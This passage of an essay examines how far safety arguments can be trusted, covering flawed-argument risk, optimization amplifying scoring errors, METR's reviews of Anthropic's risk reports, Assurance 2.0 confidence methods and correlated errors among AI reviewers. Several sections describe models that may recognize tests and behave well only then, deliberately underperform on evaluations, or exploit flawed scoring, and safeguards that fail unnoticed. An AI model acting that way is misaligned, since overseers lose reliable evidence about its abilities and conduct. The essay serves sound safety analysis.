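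Doing nothing can also be unsafe. A country that refuses a new vaccine because the safety argument for it might be flawed is still exposed to the disease. Any comparison between using a technology and doing nothing has to include the harm that the technology would prevent.

### Does a small probability need evidence?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people are too quick to assign probabilities such as 1% to dramatic claims. He made this criticism in December 2025 about *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is one of the most important things people can do. Many longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall steeply and stay low for a very long time. When critics say there is little evidence for this, some longtermists answer that even a 1% chance that it is true is enough to support their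 view, because so many future lives are at stake. Thorstad calls this answer the "nontrivial probability gambit".

Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a claim with enormous stakes. For example, someone could claim that everybody in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Thorstad would put the probability of that below 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. Detailed predictions about the far future mostly exclude one another, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who gives one of them a probability of 1% should have evidence for it.

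Thorstad's criticism also applies to P(X|¬A), although he wasn't writing about safety reports. Ord and colleagues offered no evidence for the 1 in 1,000 figure in their worked example. They also asked the collider's defenders to justify any figure below 1 in 650 without asking its critics to justify a higher one.

One way to answer the criticism is to count what would have to be true for the disaster to happen. For strangelets, strange matter would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider would have to produce negatively charged clumps of it, and those clumps would have to react with ordinary atoms readily enough to grow. If each condition had a 1 in 5 chance, given the ones before it, the risk would be 1 in 125, which is too high. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, the risk would be 1 in 1,000. That is low enough if the report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, but not if it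 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. These numbers are made up. Physicists could at least argue about the real ones, but the flaw may be in the physics they would use to choose them.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticized, replied that Thorstad had misread him and that the 1% was only an illustration. His point was that when the stakes are very high, a claim's probability must be negligible before we can set it aside, so showing that it is probably false isn't enough. He also argued that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible, so a sceptic can't just assign the burden of proof to the other side. He thought that refusing to give a number usually amounts to treating the probability as zero.

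Others thought the carol scenario was a poor comparison because it is far more specific than the time of perils, and because nobody wants it or argues for it. People do have an obvious reason to try to reduce the risk of extinction.

But another participant in the discussion used an example to show how misleading guessed probabilities can be. Seven-year-olds are asked whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance. If 60% correctly choose the 2nd and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average is about the 45th power. Children who chose large numbers for no reason determine the result. A guessed P(X|¬A) can dominate an estimate of overall risk in the same way.

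Thorstad's criticism is strongest against dangers invented for the sake of argument. It is weaker when specialists have described how the harm could happen, as they had for strangelets. Even then, it is a good reason to ask where a figure such as one in a thousand comes from.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks for this reason. For an AI that could threaten the whole species, he suggests that the risk should be no higher than commercial aviation's, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. If the safety argument for such an AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10,000 to meet that standard. Higher stakes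 mean people need to be surer that a disaster won't happen, but they don't make it more likely.

These views place the burden of proof for a new technology on different people. Ord and colleagues would ask its developers to show that harm is unlikely even if their main safety argument is wrong. Thorstad would first ask the people who fear a catastrophe for evidence that it could happen. A slightly stronger kind of steel would be acceptable under both views. With an unprecedented technology, the developers might be unable to show that a failure would be harmless, and the critics might be unable to show that it would be catastrophic. Price would then side with the critics, since a mistaken warning usually does less harm than a missed disaster.

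AI is a disputed case. Thorstad says the claim that it poses a significant near-term risk of extinction lacks enough evidence. Price answers that the objection about tiny probabilities hardly applies to AI, because some of the field's leading scientists give probabilities that are far from tiny. Their opinions are some evidence, although other experts disagree. There is also a more specific reason to expect flawed arguments about AI to be dangerous.

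### Why AI is different from a physical hazard

A mistake in an AI safety check could itself make harm more likely, because the AI's behaviour may depend on that check. A mistake in a particle collider's safety report has no such effect, since whether a strangelet forms depends on the laws of physics. The gap in the Brookhaven report could therefore go unnoticed for five years without doing any harm.

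Suppose a program scores plans for an AI, and one plan in a million is dangerous but gets the top score. Someone who picked plans at random would almost never pick such a plan, but an AI that always chooses the highest-scoring plan will choose one whenever it comes across it.

| Number of plans the AI considers | Chance that it chooses a dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
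| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The scoring program is equally reliable in every row, but the risk rises from one in a million to near certainty as the AI searches more widely.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at MIRI, pointed out in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) that selection can make a rare outcome likely. A random number drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being above 4. If you draw a million such numbers and keep the largest, it will almost certainly be above 4.

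Garrabrant used this to explain why AI might need proofs when other dangers don't. His example was the number 82,000, which is written with only zeros and ones in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5. In 2018 nobody had proved that no number above 1 can be written that way in bases 2 through 6, but a rough probability estimate suggested that such a number was extremely unlikely to exist. Garrabrant would rather have bet the world on that estimate than accepted a 1% chance of destroying it. He thought such reasoning was good enough for asteroids and plagues but not for AI, because a powerful search can turn a tiny error into a large one.

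Later theoretical work has shown that a lot depends on the kind of error. Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus a random error, and both follow the same bell curve. If the highest-scoring plan is chosen from a million, about half of its score will come from error, but its true value will still be about 3.4 standard deviations above average. Searching through more plans then finds better ones, even though their scores are exaggerated.

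The result is different if a few errors are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa and colleagues, 2024) showed that an AI can then score extremely high without doing any better by the true measure than it did before the search. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it.

Maximizing a measure that leaves something out can lead to catastrophe, not just a lack of improvement. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied cases where the things people want compete for limited resources. They proved that, under certain conditions, maximizing a measure that covers only some of those things eventually makes people worse off, with no limit on how much worse. For example, a delivery AI scored only on speed would give up a little more safety each time it could save another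 second. Stuart Russell had earlier made a similar point informally, warning that an optimizer will often set variables its designers forgot about to extreme values.

These results apply to an AI that pushes its score as high as it can, and some researchers think designers should avoid building one. Someone who cares about a friend doesn't search for whatever would look most caring. People also keep one another in check fairly well without proof of how other minds work. Developers could instead aim for an AI that tries to do the task well, and then a gap in the safety check might never cause harm.

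However, training is also a kind of search, in which developers repeatedly adjust a neural network and keep the changes that raise its score. If the scoring is flawed, training can favour an AI that benefits from the flaw, even if the AI never looks for one itself. The harm this could do depends partly on the AI's abilities. A weak AI may have no way to turn a gap in its safeguards into a catastrophe, but a more capable one might. P(X|¬A) should therefore rise as AI improves, even if the quality of safety arguments stays the same.

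### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published its second general *Risk Report*. The section on *misalignment*, where an AI acts on aims its developers did not intend, uses eight claims to argue that the risk of catastrophe is low. The report claims, for instance, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely.

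Four arguments support the last of these claims. Two support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a flaw. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, more than one of these arguments could look stronger than it is.

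METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

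The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed.

The reviewers thought Anthropic's argument was weak but still accepted its conclusion, much as mathematicians often find that a theorem is true although its proof is wrong. In the formula, P(¬A) was high and P(X|¬A) was low. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the argument had a 50% chance of being flawed and that the risk of catastrophe would then be 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw would add only 1 in 20,000 to the overall risk. If a later model were more capable, and the risk given a flawed argument rose to 1 in 100, the same argument would add 1 in 200 even though it was no more likely to be flawed.

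METR's earlier reviews had also relied on reasons of this kind. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) disagreed with part of Anthropic's case but accepted that the risk was low, citing experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) called several of the supporting claims weak but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about Opus 4.6 but much weaker evidence about a more capable successor.

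In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development.

The claim that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is also a safety argument, and it could be wrong. Anthropic admits that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. A misaligned model might also do badly on tests on purpose. The evidence that the model is weak could then fail at the same time as the evidence that it is well behaved, which is when the evidence of weakness is most needed.

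Measuring these abilities is also getting harder. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary written for security specialists, the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure further improvement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

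The margin already shows signs of shrinking. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the August report. After a more thorough review of another section, with access to extensive non-public data, METR agreed in November that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

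Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety has to rest on its training and the safeguards around it. Jurkovic and colleagues gave less weight to both, and safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its *classifiers*, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and gave one of its chemical and biological risks a worse rating as a result.

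## Can confidence in a safety argument be measured?

Anthropic's risk report rated some of its conclusions with words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". Two readers can accept the same word but interpret it differently. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where American decision-makers understood a "fair chance" of success differently. They also warn that numbers can mislead, as NASA's risk estimates did before the Challenger disaster.

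Using numbers requires distinguishing a claim from confidence in it. A *claim* is about the system, for example that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. *Confidence* is how sure an assessor is that the claim is true. Either can change without the other. If a team tests a program for another month and finds nothing wrong, the program is no more reliable than before, but people have more reason to trust it.

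In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argued that engineers had long neglected the second kind of uncertainty. British regulators already expected risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A study of computers in the nuclear industry had proposed that assessors should also be as *confident* as reasonably practicable, but by 2007 nobody had adopted this rule.

A decision-maker should also assume that the risk is higher when confidence in a claim is low, because even a small chance that the claim is badly wrong can account for most of the overall risk.

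Bloomfield and colleagues saw this effect when they asked 12 European experts to judge a safety system from a nuclear research project. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but when the researchers averaged over these experts' doubts, the failure rate was 1 in 100. An international standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, requires only 70% confidence in some of the data it relies on.

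### How long would testing take?

The most direct way to gain confidence is to run the system and count its failures. Suppose that a flight-control program must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in any hour. If the true chance were exactly one in a billion, the probability of getting through *t* hours without a failure would be:

e<sup>−t/1,000,000,000</sup>

This falls to 5% when *t* is about 3 billion, so engineers need 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the program meets its target. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand computers running side by side. If one of them failed, the engineers would have to fix the program and probably start again.

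In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They found that models that predict how a program will improve as programmers fix its bugs also needed far too much testing. According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history of the field, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini published similar results that year that also covered evidence other than tests. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing most strongly for its highest safety level, although it recognizes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

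A popular AI system can build up a record much faster than an aircraft. A chatbot that has a billion conversations a day would reach 3 billion in three days. That record could show that a common sort of mistake is extremely rare, if somebody would notice the mistake. It would provide little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe that could happen only in circumstances that haven't come up yet.

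### Assurance 2.0

Since testing can't settle the matter, safety cases combine tests with other evidence and a good deal of judgement. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 for building and checking safety cases. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they assess whether a case's logic is sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives deliberate attempts to find fault with it, and what risks remain. They aim for a case so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision.

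Steve Barrett and colleagues tried the method on AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They started from a published template for arguing that an AI model can't help cyberattackers. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on watching for new ones after release. They worked out one part of this more fully, using made-up details. The main claim in that part is that the company could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

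Three smaller claims support the claim that the company will shut the model down within seven days of a new type of attack: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five more days, and the company shuts the model down within one more day. These add up to seven days only if each step starts as soon as the last one ends. Assurance 2.0 requires people to write down conditions like this as *side-claims* because they are easy to overlook.

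The bottom level of the case is the evidence. For the shutdown claim, the evidence is a successful rehearsal of the emergency procedure, with a side-claim that the rehearsal resembled a real emergency. A reviewer might object that executives would be under pressure to keep the model online. This objection is a *defeater*, a specific doubt that would undermine the case if reviewers upheld it. Under Assurance 2.0, the shutdown claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported until somebody answers the objection.

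Reviewers also ask how much the evidence changed anyone's mind. If someone was 95% sure of a claim before a test and 96% sure after it, almost none of their confidence comes from the test.

### Seven components at 99.3%

Assessors put numbers on their confidence only after checking the logic and dealing with the defeaters. The seven-day claim has seven components: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that the steps follow without delay. Assurance 2.0 originally let assessors combine their confidence in these components either by multiplying the values or by adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100%.

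For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the components confidences between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gives 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The second method adds the doubts, which total 150%, so it gives no confidence in the claim.

They then worked backwards to find how sure an assessor would have to be of each component, *p*, to reach 95% overall:

- Multiplying: p<sup>7</sup> = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927
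- Adding doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Both are about 99.3%. A complete safety case would be much larger than this fragment, and 95% would be a low standard for a catastrophic risk. The same arithmetic gives the confidence each component would need in more demanding cases.

| Overall confidence wanted | With 7 components | With 100 components |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% each (a doubt of 1 in 140) | 99.95% each (1 in 2,000) |
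| 99.9% | 99.986% each (1 in 7,000) | 99.999% each (1 in 100,000) |

If a safety case had 100 parts and confidence in each was 99.3%, multiplying those confidences would give about 50% confidence in the whole case, and adding up the 0.7% doubts would guarantee only 30%. Barrett and colleagues thought even 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for claims about how people will behave in an emergency.

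They caution that their result applies only to an argument whose claims are independent and must all be true. The second condition matters more, because a claim backed by several separate arguments can still hold if one of them fails, so the components don't all have to be so certain.

Independence matters less than they suggest. Multiplying the confidence in each claim requires it, but adding the doubts gives a safe minimum for overall confidence however the claims are related, as Patrick Suppes's theorem about valid arguments shows. That minimum can be too pessimistic when the claims are related. Suppose one overworked team handles the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown, and the only serious doubt about any component is whether this team can cope. The components would then all hold or all fail, and 95% confidence in each would be enough for 95% overall. The fragment therefore requires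 somewhere between 95% and 99.3% confidence in each component.

Both methods also penalize thoroughness. Each extra claim adds some doubt, so a team that states a hidden assumption gets a lower score than one that leaves it out. Assurance 2.0 let assessors adjust the result by hand to compensate, which brought back the personal judgement that the calculation was supposed to limit.

### Language models as the experts

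Someone still has to supply the numbers for the individual components. The *Delphi method* is a common way to collect expert opinions. Each expert gives an estimate, sees a summary of the others' answers, and may then revise it. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds ended when the estimates were close enough, or after the fifth round. The final figure gave more weight to the copies whose answers changed least.

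The panel answered 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events after the model's training data ended. It was better *calibrated* than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The panel tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed more, although the evidence for this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

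Calibration is a limited test. If 40% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. The panel's answers were less extreme than the website's, so part of the panel's advantage may have come from avoiding strong predictions. The questions were also general and had known answers, while a question about a future AI emergency has no known answer.

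The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in the cyber template were to hold up. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down. It gave only 19% to the eighth, which was that a model would scheme to get around the training developers use to bring out its hidden abilities.

When the researchers ran the procedure ten times, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points. They counted this consistency as a strength, because outsiders can repeat the process and check it. But all 50 experts were the same model, so they shared any errors it made, and running it again would repeat them. The consistency is also poor by the standard of the seven-day claim, which allows each component a doubt of only 0.7 percentage points. The panel's estimates varied by six to ten times that much between runs. Newer models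 should do better, but someone would have to test them on safety questions to find out.

### Implausible results

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, two safety researchers at NASA, examined twelve methods for measuring confidence in a safety argument. They published a journal version the following year. Most of the inventors had supported their method with one worked example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway repeated the examples where they could, changed some details, and checked whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible results from nine of the twelve methods. Of the other three, two had no example that they could repeat, and the third had one that wasn't suited to the test.

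One method calculated confidence in a system's safety partly from confidence that the list of its hazards was complete. In the original example, 85% confidence in the list gave 89% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86%, so the method would still have given high confidence in safety to someone who was almost certain that the list had gaps.

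Another method let good evidence about most hazards mask very poor evidence about one. It gave a score of 0.765 out of 1 to a system with 21 hazards, 20 of them well controlled, even though the evidence on the remaining hazard was very poor. When the researchers described 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score dropped to 0.079, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

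A third method scored a hazard list on whether a different person had checked it and whether there were attendance records and information about the staff's competence. A list from two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get top marks, because that record is information about their competence.

Graydon and Holloway argued that nobody had shown that ordinary safety analysts would get trustworthy figures from these methods, and that a number can make a guess look more reliable than it is. They did not conclude that probability theory was wrong. They also pointed out that repeatable answers needn't be accurate, since a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.

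Many practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods. Only one had a positive view, and that person had found that experts could give useful estimates.

### The revised method

Assurance 2.0 was not among the twelve methods, and its inventors have a good answer to some of the criticisms. They calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound, so they would already have rejected a case that relied on a hazard list in which they had only 0.1% confidence. With 85% confidence in the list, their method gives 76.5% confidence in safety, which is lower than confidence in the list, as it should be.

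In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their general recommendation to multiply confidences or add doubts, because the results were always very low and barely depended on the argument's content. They now advise assessors to choose a formula according to how the parts of the argument fit together. The choice of formula can affect the result more than the confidences themselves. This table uses three parts with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

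| How the three parts support the conclusion | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may be related in any way | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each deals with a separate third of the hazards | 85% |
| Each removes doubts about the whole conclusion, independently of the others | 99.7% |

An assessor who wrongly treats related arguments as independent could report a doubt of 0.3% when the evidence justifies far more. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording the assumption of independence as a side-claim, and lowering the confidence figure if assessors aren't sure the assumption holds.

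The new rules don't improve the result for the AI example, because each of its steps depends on the one before. Nobody can respond to an attack that nobody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying the confidences is the right method there, as long as each confidence assumes that the earlier steps worked. A company that wanted 95% confidence in the seven-day claim would still need about 99.3% in each component.

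The revised method avoids the counterexamples that Graydon and Holloway published, but this does not show that its figures are accurate. The 2025 report supports the method with worked examples, a kind of support that Graydon and Holloway thought inadequate. They had suggested checking whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The second test is hard to run because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential.

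### What rough numbers are good for

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly defend measuring confidence as a way to find weak points and compare arguments. In one of their examples, engineers trust a program because it passed its tests. The tests use a separate standard, called an *oracle*, to decide whether each answer is right, and the original argument assumed that the oracle was correct. In a probability model of the argument, a faulty program would pass about 33% of the time, largely because of the weak oracle. This fell to 13% after they added a check that the specification was clear enough to test against. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the probabilities, but anyone who built the model would have had to notice that nobody had checked the oracle.

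Barrett and colleagues used their figures in a similar way to decide which doubt to investigate first. Overcoming the doubt about detecting attacks would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while overcoming the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. These inputs were invented too, and different guesses could reverse the order. A team can check for this by trying several sets of numbers. If the same doubt comes first each time, the team can start with it without knowing which set is right.

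Another option is to put the probability into the claim. Instead of making the absolute claim that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, a company could say that the chance of an attack causing more than a certain amount of damage is below 1%. People can be more confident in this weaker claim, and engineers know what they have to show. Barrett and colleagues suggest testing this approach in future work.

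The precision a confidence figure needs depends on its use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency that puts confidence into the same formula that Ord and colleagues used. If a flawed argument would leave a 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, a doubt of 5% adds 1 in 20,000 to the overall risk and a doubt of 10% adds 1 in 10,000. Both are far too high for a threat to everyone alive, so a rough estimate is enough to reject the case. Approving the case is harder because the doubt would have to be below 1 in 1,000 to keep the added risk below one in a million, and nobody has shown that any of these methods can distinguish a doubt of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100.

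## What makes a hidden flaw less likely?

People can reduce the doubt about a safety argument, even though they can't measure it very precisely. One way is to find a second argument for the same conclusion, which helps most if its mistakes are independent of those in the first. But both arguments could fail together if, for example, they rely on the same faulty measurement. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several arguments or safeguards at once.

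Suppose each argument has its own 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that ruins them all.

| Number of arguments | Chance that all fail, without a shared fault | Chance that all fail, with the shared fault included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 909 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared fault makes it about a hundred times more likely that two arguments both fail. A third argument then adds almost nothing, so an assessor would do better to look for what the first two have in common.

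### The case against dangerous black holes

The case that the Large Hadron Collider would not create dangerous black holes shows how hard it is to tell whether arguments are independent. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) combined three arguments: that tiny black holes would decay, that any stable ones would keep their electric charge, and that dense stars have survived, which rules out danger from any that lost it.

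The arguments about decay and charge rely on similar quantum physics, which helps here, though it would normally be a weakness. If physicists are wrong about the quantum effects that make black holes decay, they are probably also wrong about the effects that would remove the charge. The black holes would then stay charged, so those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and the survival of both would show that such black holes are harmless. Only an error that prevented decay but still let the charge escape would be dangerous.

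Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens, but they had a rough idea where such an error might lie. A black hole loses charge through events outside its horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, while decay involves the horizon itself. They therefore added the argument about stars, which depends mostly on how ordinary matter behaves at distances much larger than the black hole.

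In theories that would let the collider make black holes, gravity is unusually strong below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system will last. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars, but astronomers see white dwarfs over a billion years old. Because the two ranges overlap, either limit could be wrong by a factor of ten and every distance would still be covered.

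The arguments still share some possible sources of error. Those about charge and about stars both depend on the assumption that cosmic rays have made plenty of black holes. The same two people wrote the whole case, and one of them worked for CERN. Ord and colleagues warn that wanting a particular answer is a likely source of bias in risk assessment, and that bias could affect every part of a case like this.

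### Programmers who worked apart

Software engineers hoped that programmers working separately would make independent mistakes. Several people would each write the same program, and a computer would run all the versions and use the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and the system disconnected if the programs disagreed for too long.

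John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million simulated cases and compared its answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

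Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Even the student who had done the most professional work on such systems made several mistakes that others also made.

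A second program was still well worth having. The published counts imply that the average program failed in about 700 of the million cases, while two programs picked at random failed together in about 13. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together in about 0.4. The second program therefore cut failures by a factor of about 50, rather than the nearly 2,000 expected if failures were independent.

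Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might give different results. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the pair accused some of them of making inaccurate statements. But Les Hatton partially repeated the experiment with a different problem and also did not find that the versions failed independently, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Hatton later showed that using several versions could still make a system usefully more reliable.

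People can fail together without copying each other, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a formula from this research to a builder who may introduce a flaw and a tester who may miss it:

chance that a flaw gets through = (average of b × average of t) + covariance of b and t

Here b is the chance that the builder introduces a flaw in a given situation, and t is the chance that the tester misses it. The covariance measures how b and t vary together across situations. It is positive if the situations that confuse the builder also tend to confuse the tester.

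The same reasoning applies when two people review a safety argument. Suppose they work independently and each misses 10% of serious flaws. If all flaws were equally hard to spot, only 1% would get past both reviewers. But suppose 90% of flaws are easy to spot, and each reviewer misses 2% of those but 82% of the hard ones. Each still misses 10% overall, but nearly 7% of flaws now get past both.

Independence is also hard to prove when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Someone who multiplies two small probabilities to get one in a million therefore relies on an assumption that tests can't confirm.

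### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied what happens when two related arguments support the same claim. They imagined a safety system that should fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One argument was that the system had passed thousands of tests without a failure. Each answer was judged against a standard called the oracle. The other argument was a proof that the system met its specification. The two arguments are related because a mistake in the specification may carry over into the oracle.

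In one example, each of two arguments alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and combining them cut the doubt to 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have wrongly given 1.4%.

Adding a successful second argument can even lower confidence. In another example, an assessor starts 80% confident in the claim. Successful tests alone would raise this to 99.96%, and a successful proof alone to 96.6%. With both, the assessor is only 96.7% confident, so adding the proof to the tests raises the doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%.

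This happens because the assessor gave the system less than a 1% chance of passing a proof against a correct specification, but assumed it would certainly pass against a faulty one. The successful proof therefore raises the probability of a faulty specification from about 1 in 3,000 to nearly 4%. A teacher might similarly suspect a leaked answer key if a struggling pupil got full marks. If the specification is faulty, the oracle probably is too, and the clean test record then provides little evidence.

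Littlewood and Wright used these numbers to show that the effect is possible, and did not claim that real experts think this way. Still, assessors have reason to be suspicious when a new system passes a difficult check much more easily than they expected.

### Do AI reviewers make the same mistakes?

A company could ask several language models to look for flaws in a safety argument. This helps more if the models miss different flaws.

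*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies.

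Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. On one set of questions, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, they provided about as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

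Weaker models tended to make different mistakes. When the researchers added five of them to a panel of six leading models, the panel went from being worth about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the three leading models alone still reached the right verdict by majority vote more often than the mixed panel (93.3% against 91.5%), so a company shouldn't choose reviewers only for their variety.

Unanimous agreement can be especially misleading. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the models' errors had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. They were actually right 90.9% of the time, so they were wrong about a thousand times as often as they would have been with independent errors.

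Forecasts by different AI models may be even less independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. This matters for any safety argument that depends on predicting how people will use an AI or respond to an emergency.

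A majority vote among AI models can discard a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Someone who uses AI to review a safety argument should therefore look into objections from a single model instead of letting the others outvote it. This will produce more false alarms, but a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed flaw.

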